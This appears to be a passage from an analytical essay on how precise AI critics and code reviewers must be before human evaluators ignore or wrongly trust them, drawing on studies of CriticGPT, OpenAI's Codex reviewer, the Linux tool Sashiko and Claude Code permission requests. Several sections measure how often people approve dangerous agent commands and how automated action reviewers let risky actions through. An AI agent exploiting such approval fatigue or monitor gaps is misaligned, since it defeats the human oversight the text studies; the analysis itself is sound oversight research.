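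In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the AI had little confidence, including difficult science problems and tests of whether someone was lying. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but where the AI was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

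Xu and colleagues conclude that people benefited by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching the AI's errors. Accuracy didn't drop where the AI was wrong, but this is not very reassuring, because people answered most of these questions incorrectly without help, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. The comparison between assisted and unassisted people also couldn't detect fatigue, because it didn't measure how their responses changed over successive questions.

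Evaluators who share a critic may also start to make the same mistakes. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close (5.25 and 5.75), but the gap between the highest and lowest rating was one point with the shared critique, compared with five among the original reviewers.

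The narrower range may reflect anchoring, in which people stay close to a judgement they have already seen. Four ratings are far too few to establish this, and the original reviewers were different people who had written their own critiques. If the effect is real, averaging several evaluators' ratings would not remove an error they all took from the critic. Each person had only one critique, so the trial could not measure fatigue.

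Acceptance of false advice is compatible with the hospital evidence because the detectors were very different. Most alarms in the hospital studies were false or useless, while the DeepMind assistant was right more than half the time even on its hardest sentences. In the chemical-plant experiments, people also acted without checking when an alarm was usually right. An evaluator could plausibly trust a precise critic too much and ignore an imprecise one.

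### Precision and rejected comments in AI code review

To count how often evaluators reject true critiques, researchers must first know which critiques are true, and this can be hard to determine. OpenAI now uses an AI reviewer, part of its programming agent Codex, on all code changes in its internal repositories. In a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz, who worked on CriticGPT and later on this reviewer, recalls several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the reviewer was right. Few developers would spend an hour on a comment that looks wrong, so some true comments probably get rejected without anyone finding out.

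Trębacz adds that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of errors annotated by experts for testing critics, similarly reports that experts could not always agree on where an error lay, even when they knew both the correct answer and the flawed one. A critic's measured precision therefore depends partly on how well the people judging it understand its comments, as Coverity found with its bug reports.

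OpenAI has a clear preference about the balance between precision and recall. A heading in Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues' post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) reads "Precision is more important for usability than recall." They argue that people bypass a noisy system, and they accepted somewhat lower recall to retain developers' trust. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. In the notation of the checking rule, with W for that damage, this means

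p × V − c − (1 − p) × W > 0, or equivalently p > (c + W) / (V + W)

With the earlier figures of V = 100, c = 5 and W = 20, the break-even precision is 21% under OpenAI's version and 5% under the simpler rule. The simpler rule counts only the time spent checking a false warning. OpenAI's version also counts further harm, such as lost trust or a mistaken change by a developer who checks the warning and still believes it.

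Trębacz and colleagues don't report measured values for these quantities or an experiment in which developers used a noisier reviewer. Their preference is therefore a judgement from experience, much like Coverity's 30% rule. They also limit it to reviewers whose comments people read. An automated checker used only to train a model can be more sensitive, because its false alarms don't take up anyone's attention.

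Developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. By Google's definition, the other 47.3% are effective false positives. Over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive, but this leaves out everyone who didn't react, as Google's not-useful rate does. Neither figure measures how many comments are true, and developers may follow a false one because Codex can make the change for them. We also can't detect fatigue from the published averages, but OpenAI could look for it by checking whether individual developers act on fewer comments as they receive more.

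Some people also trust the reviewer too much when it reports no problems. Trębacz says that developers at OpenAI have begun to treat a review without complaints as a sign that the code is safe. This mistake does more harm if a company makes its critic more precise by letting it miss more bugs.

### Changes with practice and exposure

Unusually, Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with raters from the same pool as the raters gained practice. In the later rounds, showing raters only the evidence no longer helped, and assistance that included the AI's conclusions became harmful.

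If raters had learned to ignore the assistant, its advice should have stopped affecting their accuracy. Instead it lowered their accuracy, which suggests that they were still accepting some of its mistakes. Suppose a practised rater judges 71% of the hard sentences correctly without help but adopts the AI's verdict on a random half of them. Since the AI is right about 60% of the time, the rater's accuracy falls to about 66%. For a beginner who is right 55% of the time, the same habit raises accuracy to about 58%. Trusting the AI can therefore help a rater at first and do harm once the rater improves, even if the rater pays as much attention as before. The study could detect a change over time, but it is weak evidence of fatigue because better judgement could explain the change.

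More direct evidence comes from people who supervise AI agents that edit files and run commands. These agents can ask the user for permission before taking a potentially risky action. The request works like a warning that the action might do harm, so a user who approves it without looking has in effect ignored an alarm. Unlike a critic, though, the agent isn't reporting that anything is wrong.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

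A high approval rate doesn't show that users are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to decide whether Codex may act outside its restricted workspace. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it approves about 99% of requests. The two products differ, but an automated reviewer doesn't get tired, so a high approval rate can occur without fatigue.

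Claude Code's users are also selective, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic suggests that they may scrutinise plans more closely, but they may also disagree with a plan more often than with a single command.

Anthropic measured attention directly in a study where 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks with Claude Code. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

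Fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who approved them quickly from the start, or they may have been tired or eager to finish. The stakes were also low because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

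Repetition within the session can explain only part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may have brought the habit from previous work, and others may not have understood the command.

The decline also doesn't show whether the cause is habituation or reasoned discounting, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good grounds to expect another. To separate the two, an experimenter would again have to vary the share of dangerous requests while holding the total number fixed.

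Outside the experiment, many users avoid permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, often one broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". Users who do this resemble the Google developers who hid a checker's output, though they may want the agent to work for hours without interruption.

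Trębacz and colleagues also say that users approve commands without fully understanding them because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. Fewer requests could help a tired user but not one who can't tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

Both companies now offer automatic review in place of most requests. Anthropic's version shows how much recall a company may give up to avoid false alarms. Its first filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a second, slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first filter alone would catch about 9 of them and flag 849 harmless actions. With the second check, the system would catch about 8 and flag 40 harmless ones, so precision would rise from about 1% to 17%. Anthropic acknowledges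 that the 17% miss rate may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few of the testers seem to have done so.

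## Applying the tolerated error rates to AI critics

The percentages quoted for noisy tools are a mix of limits that a company or a researcher proposed and error rates measured in tools people were already using.

| Setting | Figure | What the percentage counts | Who chose it | Could users walk away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, compiler errors | 0% | Errors that lead to no positive action, out of all errors shown | Google's engineers | No, the error stops the build |
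| Google, code review | Under 10% | Warnings that lead to no positive action, out of all warnings shown | One Google engineer, "somewhat arbitrarily" | Yes, they could ignore any warning |
| Coverity | Goal under 20%, trouble above 30% | False reports, out of all reports | The company's founders, from experience | Yes, they could refuse to buy |
| Microsoft survey | At most 15–20% | False warnings that developers said they would accept | Two researchers, from 375 responses | Yes, but the question was hypothetical |
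| Laboratory aids | 70% | Cases classified correctly, including correct silences | Nobody, it comes from a line fitted to experiments | Only by ignoring the aid |
| Monitors for adult hospital patients | 64–99% | Alarms that needed no clinical response | Nobody, researchers measured it | No |
| Drug warnings in New York health centres | Over 99% | Warnings that clinicians overrode | Nobody, researchers measured it | Only by overriding each one |
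| OpenAI's code reviewer | 47.3% | Comments that led to no code change | Nobody, OpenAI measured it | Yes, they could ignore any comment |

Google, Coverity and the Microsoft researchers proposed limits on error rates. The figures for monitors, drug warnings and OpenAI's reviewer only record the rates people received, not what they would tolerate if they had a choice. The laboratory figure rises as the tool improves, unlike all the others, which rise as the tool gets worse.

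Google's figure of about 10% for tolerated false warnings in code review would apply to false critiques from an AI critic only if the two percentages counted the same thing. Evaluators would also have to resemble Google's developers in how long they take to check a warning, how freely they can ignore it and how often they learn that it was false.

### Coverity's limits in the Linux debate

Linux kernel developers argued over a similar inference in 2026. They were discussing Sashiko, which uses a language model to review patches, or proposed code changes. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, had announced that he would not apply a patch until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted every question in Sashiko's review.

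mirabilos (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, ridiculed the idea that a 20% false-positive rate was acceptable if the tool found some bugs. In the same thread on the news site LWN, a developer called pm215 cited Coverity's experience that a rate above 30% is bad, and its goal of staying below 20%. Another developer, pbonzini, replied that Coverity's paper was about a different kind of report, and that a tool able to look up related code and understand variable names could afford a higher rate. pm215 disagreed, because someone has to read, understand and dismiss a false report whatever tool produced it.

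The checking rule partly supports both arguments. A deeper analysis may find bugs that are more valuable to find, which lowers the break-even precision, but its false reports are no quicker to dismiss and may take longer. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 findings by topic. Those about interactions between new and existing code averaged 103 words, compared with 74 for those about the patch alone.

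People who worked with Sashiko differed widely in how many false comments they would accept. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), who reviews memory-management patches, objected to Morton's rule in the email thread *mm/huge_memory* and estimated that about half of Sashiko's comments were valid. He had suggested waiting until more than 90% were valid before making replies compulsory, but later in the same discussion he called anything above about 50% a reasonable request. Morton (2026), in the thread *khugepaged*, wrote that keeping bugs out of Linux was so important that he would be happy with "a lot less than 50%". He would therefore accept a far higher share of false comments than the 30% at which Coverity expected trouble.

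### What the percentage counts

Sashiko's record looks very different depending on whether one counts reviews or individual comments. Morton searched his emails about its reviews and found 22 replies in which the patch's author agreed that something needed changing, 2 in which the author saw no need, and 1 that he couldn't classify. By that count, 88% of the reviews were useful. Stoakes added ten reviews that had received no reply, which reduced the figure to 63%. He also pointed out that a review counted as useful if even one of its comments was right, whereas only about half of the individual comments were right.

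A critique from an AI critic can contain several claims, so a limit on the share of critiques with at least one false claim is stricter than the same limit on the share of claims that are false. Suppose that every critique makes three claims and that each is true or false independently of the others. The chance that all three are true is the cube of the share of claims that are true. If 90% of claims are true, 27% of critiques contain at least one false claim. If 80% are true, 49% of critiques do, and if 70% are true, 66% do.

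If a critic makes three claims per critique and 10% of its claims are false, more than a quarter of its critiques would contain at least one false claim, assuming errors are independent. To keep that share to 10%, about 96.5% of claims would have to be true. If errors cluster, as when one misreading of the task makes all three claims false, the same number of false claims affects fewer critiques.

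The base rate also matters. As a second example, suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones.

| Share of outputs that are flawed | Flawed outputs flagged per 1,000 | Sound outputs flagged per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

When half the outputs are flawed, this critic nearly meets a limit of 10% false flags. When 1% are flawed, it could meet the limit only by wrongly flagging no more than about 0.09% of sound outputs, or one in 1,100. Evaluators could see the critic's precision fall even if the critic hadn't changed, because the model they were evaluating had improved. In tests on planted bugs, which OpenAI used for much of its work on CriticGPT, the share of flawed outputs is closer to 50% than to 1%, or above 50%, so these tests can make a critic look more precise than it would be on ordinary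 outputs.

When 5% of outputs are flawed, the critic wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, 70% of its flags are false, and it classifies 89.5% of all outputs correctly. Someone who mistook the 10% for the quantity that Google limits would approve a critic whose flags are mostly false.

Google's measure is also hard to apply to AI critics because it counts warnings that developers don't act on, whether or not the warnings are wrong. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments that AI tools had made on open-source projects. People had marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. About 93% of the unresolved comments had no reply, so it's unclear whether developers thought them false, thought them trivial or never read them.

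The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 of them the developer had rejected the comment as incorrect, but in 114 the developer had accepted it without marking it as resolved. Conversely, *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cautions that closing a thread, or even applying a suggested edit, doesn't establish that anyone has repaired the fault.

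Counting code changes instead of closed threads gives much lower figures. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments by human reviewers led to a change, while the figure for valid AI comments ranged from 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool. By Google's definition, about 81% of the valid comments from even the best tool were effective false positives. A 10% limit on inaction would have ruled out both the AI tools and the human reviewers.

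### The cost of checking a claim

Sadowski and colleagues require warnings in Google's code review to be understandable to any engineer and to explain how to fix the problem, so engineers should be able to check most of them quickly. A critic's claim about a long argument or an unfamiliar program can take much longer to check, as with the comments that an OpenAI researcher needed an hour to verify. Stoakes complains that Sashiko's reports are often so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they are relevant.

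The value of catching an error varies even more. In a third illustration, an evaluator needs three minutes to check any claim. If correcting an awkward phrase is worth four minutes, the break-even precision for claims about phrasing is 75%. If catching a dangerous drug dose is worth ten hours, the break-even precision for claims about doses is 0.5%. With the critic from the second illustration, claims about phrasing would not be worth checking when 5% of outputs are flawed, but claims about doses would be worth checking even when only 1% are.

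This assumes that the evaluator always recognises a false claim after checking it. If a false claim still persuades the evaluator in a share q of cases, and each such mistake does harm W, then q × W takes the place of W in OpenAI's version of the rule:

p > (c + q × W) / (V + q × W)

If changing a correct dose does as much harm as losing one hour, and false claims persuade the evaluator half the time, the break-even precision rises from 0.5% to 5.2%. If they persuade the evaluator every time, it rises to 9.5%, and the critic with 7% precision does more harm than good. How easily false claims persuade the evaluator can therefore matter more than the few minutes spent reading each one.

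The ten hours also benefit the company or its users, not the evaluator. A contractor who earns a fixed fee per critique loses time on every check and gains nothing from a rare catch. A company that calculates its break-even precision from V therefore can't assume that its evaluators will use the same threshold.

### Compulsory critiques and missing feedback

Google's developers can ignore a review comment, and Coverity's customers could refuse to buy the product. An evaluator whose job is to respond to critiques can do neither, but can still respond to every claim without checking any. The company would then record full use of the critic, and could detect the evaluator's loss of interest only from the quality of the judgements.

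The effect of fatigue also depends on the default. In ordinary code review, a developer who does nothing leaves the comment unanswered, so fatigue could lead to ignored warnings. In the tests by McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT's comments were already in place and a contractor who did nothing accepted them all, so the same fatigue could lead to accepted false claims.

Stoakes expected a compulsory rule to have this effect on Linux patches. He described a new engineer who repeatedly revises a patch to fix nonexistent problems that Sashiko reported, until reviewers have to intervene. iabervon (2026) argues similarly in *False positive identification rate* that a reviewer that catches half of all bugs still makes the code worse if its false comments lead developers to introduce twice as many. Another commenter, Paf, had never seen Sashiko wrongly insist that something was a bug, and thought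 this worry overblown. Neither commenter had measured how often it happens.

Evaluators may also get less feedback than developers. A developer may discover that a warning was false by running a test or asking the person who wrote the code, while an evaluator may submit a judgement and never find out whether the critic was right. Participants in the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues knew how often the alarm was right, so those results can't show how people treat a critic whose precision they can't learn.

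Without feedback, persuasive false claims also improve a critic's reputation. If 70% of claims are true and evaluators also believe half of the false ones, they will think the critic is right 85% of the time. This is the reverse of Coverity's cycle of distrust, in which customers mistook true reports for false ones.

Warning people about the critic's mistakes may not prevent this. Jain and colleagues told raters in several places that the AI assistant's information could be misleading. When the assistant had judged a sentence correctly, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the assistant had misjudged a sentence, raters who saw this information did significantly worse than raters without help, who were right 61.5% of the time.

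If a critic is right more often than not, people therefore seem more likely to accept its false claims than to develop alarm fatigue. The consequences of accepting them could also be harder to notice. McAleese and colleagues point out that critics may introduce consistent new biases into people's judgements, and that training a model on those judgements may make the model worse. If evaluators repeatedly accept the same false objection, the model will learn to avoid something harmless.

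### Limits by severity and audience

Applying a single error limit to all claims can remove the most valuable ones. Suppose a critic makes 80 claims about minor flaws, of which 90% are true, and 20 about dangerous flaws, of which 30% are true. Overall, 78% of the claims are true. A company that required 90% could meet its limit by suppressing the claims about dangerous flaws, but it would miss six real dangerous flaws. By the break-even figures in the third illustration, both groups were worth checking.

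Participants in the Linux debate came fairly close to agreeing on this. Roman Gushchin, who develops Sashiko, thought it reasonable to demand answers to comments of critical or high severity, but not to every comment. Stoakes also wanted to concentrate on the most severe reports, but only where checking them didn't take too long, and would leave the decision to the maintainers of each part of the code.

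Setting different error limits by severity works only if the severity ratings are accurate, and a language model can rate a trivial flaw as critical. A company would need to measure precision at each level and check how often experts agree with the assigned level. It could also let the people responsible for a task decide which flaws matter. Trębacz and colleagues allowed custom instructions for each project in OpenAI's reviewer, because even a correct comment can have negative value, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

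Claims that are too noisy for ordinary evaluators can go to specialists, as uncertain security reports do at Facebook. In the example with 100 claims, a specialist could check the 20 about dangerous flaws in an hour, at three minutes each, and find six real flaws. On a larger scale, the specialists would soon be overloaded too. If 1% of 100,000 outputs were flawed, the critic from the second illustration would raise 10,700 flags, which would take 535 hours to check at the same rate.

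Specialists would therefore need a way to decide what to check first. McAleese and colleagues found a promising method, which uses a model trained on people's ratings to score CriticGPT's critiques. Choosing the tasks with high-scoring critiques raised the chance of finding a problem and reduced the rate of invented problems. The low-scoring critiques presumably still contained some real problems, so specialists would have to sample those too.

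It also helps to send a critic's reports first to the people who can check them most easily. pbonzini thought Sashiko's reports were worth reading for the author of a complex patch, who knows the code, but not yet for maintainers, who have many patches to get through. In *Stop false review statements*, Theodore Tso (2026) describes a trial by the developers of ext4, a Linux file system. They first sent Sashiko's reviews only to the patch authors and the maintainer, and decided to send them to the whole mailing list after these recipients found the false-positive rate low enough. Tso doesn't give the rate, but the recipients judged it from Sashiko's own reviews, so the developers didn't have to rely on a figure from another tool.

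### Quicker checks and fewer noisy categories

When a critic's claims take less time to check, its break-even precision falls proportionally. If a critic reports a bug along with an input that makes the program fail, an evaluator might confirm it in one minute instead of reading code for ten, and the critic would need only a tenth of the precision. A critic that can't produce such an input could at least point to the exact line or quote the source that contradicts the answer.

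Cynthia and colleagues found that a code suggestion developers could apply directly was the best predictor of whether they resolved an AI comment. They resolved long and complex comments less often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* reports that developers acted more often on comments that consisted mostly of code. But a ready-made fix also makes a false comment easier to accept, so these results don't show that developers checked the claims more carefully.

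Jain and colleagues could separate the two effects because they knew the right answers. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right about 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and 64% of those it had misjudged. Both figures are higher than for raters without help, though the second difference was not significant. Search results without the quotations made no significant difference in either case. A debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts also made no significant difference, perhaps because raters ignored it. These results suggest that an AI critic should give a short, directly relevant piece of evidence for each claim and leave out the confident conclusion.

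Removing a noisy category of findings from reviews can help a few patch authors a lot even if it hardly changes the average review. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* reports that about 9% of findings were about bugs that predated the patch. Four in five reviews contained no such findings, but in the other fifth they made up 28% of the text on average. Some of these bugs were serious, so sending them to the code's maintainers would be better than suppressing them.

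The same analysis shows why a team should measure a source of noise before removing it. Its author had also suspected that Sashiko annoyed people by reporting the same old bugs on patch after patch, but found practically no repetition. The analysis sorted findings by topic but did not test whether they were correct, so it can't show which topics had the most false claims.

Other false claims come from missing information. In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the most common reason for rejecting a comment was that the developer had written the code that way on purpose (112 of 470). In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers blamed incorrect AI feedback on missing unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% on missing code or documents from outside the change. More than half (55%) gave the AI instructions specific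 to their team or repository. An AI critic makes the same kind of mistake if it calls an answer too short without knowing that the user asked for one sentence. Telling the critic about the request would remove these objections without hiding real flaws.

### The case for high recall

These measures all aim to reduce noise, but missed flaws do harm too. Evaluators need a critic mainly for the flaws they would overlook, and if the critic misses one too, the model may learn from the evaluators' approval. Gushchin asked Stoakes to imagine a system that finds every bug with a false-positive rate of 20%, and wrote that he found the idea attractive. Coverity's founders aimed for about the same rate, so they would probably have agreed.

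Real critics have to give up more precision to find the remaining flaws. Suppose evaluators review 2,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed. The critic from the second illustration flags 80 of the flawed outputs and 190 sound ones. A more sensitive critic flags 95 flawed outputs and 570 sound ones. The more sensitive critic raises 395 more flags, of which only 15 are true. If each check takes three minutes, checking the extra flags takes nearly 20 hours, or 79 minutes for each additional flaw found. That much time is easily justified to catch a dangerous drug dose, but not an awkward phrase.

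However, this calculation depends on evaluators treating the longer list as carefully as the shorter one. If they recognise all 80 flaws with the first critic, they must recognise at least 84% of the 95 with the second, or they will find fewer flaws overall. Roden's participants did so with intrusion alerts, which is encouraging, but they had no other tasks.

False comments may also be useful. Matthew Brost, a graphics developer, told Morton that about half of Sashiko's comments were right, and that even the others generally helped him question the assumptions behind a patch. Another commenter on LWN, khim, argued that most of a language model's false reports concern code tricky enough to deserve an explanatory note. If the author adds one, the report isn't an effective false positive by Google's definition. This benefit is smaller for an evaluator who is judging an answer, since nobody will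 revise the answer to make it clearer.

### Planted flaws and false critiques

A company can test whether evaluators still check claims by planting some that it already knows to be true or false. It could give evaluators a flawed output with a critique that correctly describes the flaw, or a sound output with a critique that invents one. OpenAI already has material for the first kind, because its contractors described each bug they inserted. The table shows hypothetical results for 100 claims of each kind.

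| Evaluators' state | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 30 | 80% |
| Later, with alarm fatigue | 60 | 10 | 75% |
| Later, with careless acceptance | 95 | 65 | 65% |

Accuracy falls in both later cases, but the remedies differ. Evaluators who dismiss too much need a more precise critic or a lighter load. Those who accept too much need evidence they can check, and perhaps a form that requires them to confirm each claim instead of deleting the ones they reject. A company that recorded only accuracy, or only the share of claims accepted, could easily choose the wrong remedy.

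Such a test needs many claims. An evaluator who accepts 6 of 20 planted false claims has an estimated rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. To detect a moderate change, the company would have to pool results from many evaluators. It would also have to follow the same people over time so that it doesn't mistake a change of staff for fatigue.

The planted flaws should also resemble natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe and harder to find than those ChatGPT produced by itself. Planting also changes the base rate. If 1% of outputs are flawed and the company adds flaws to another 5%, evaluators will see six times as many flawed outputs, which may keep them more alert.

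Revealing the planted claims afterwards would give evaluators some of the feedback they lack. Stoakes asked for something simpler on Sashiko's website, a tick or a cross to show which comments a developer accepts. That would help find noisy categories, but it would count a false comment as a success if it persuaded the developer. Planted claims avoid this problem because the company knows the answer in advance. Telling evaluators the answers would probably make them more careful, though, so the company would need to keep some evaluators uninformed to learn how people behave without feedback.
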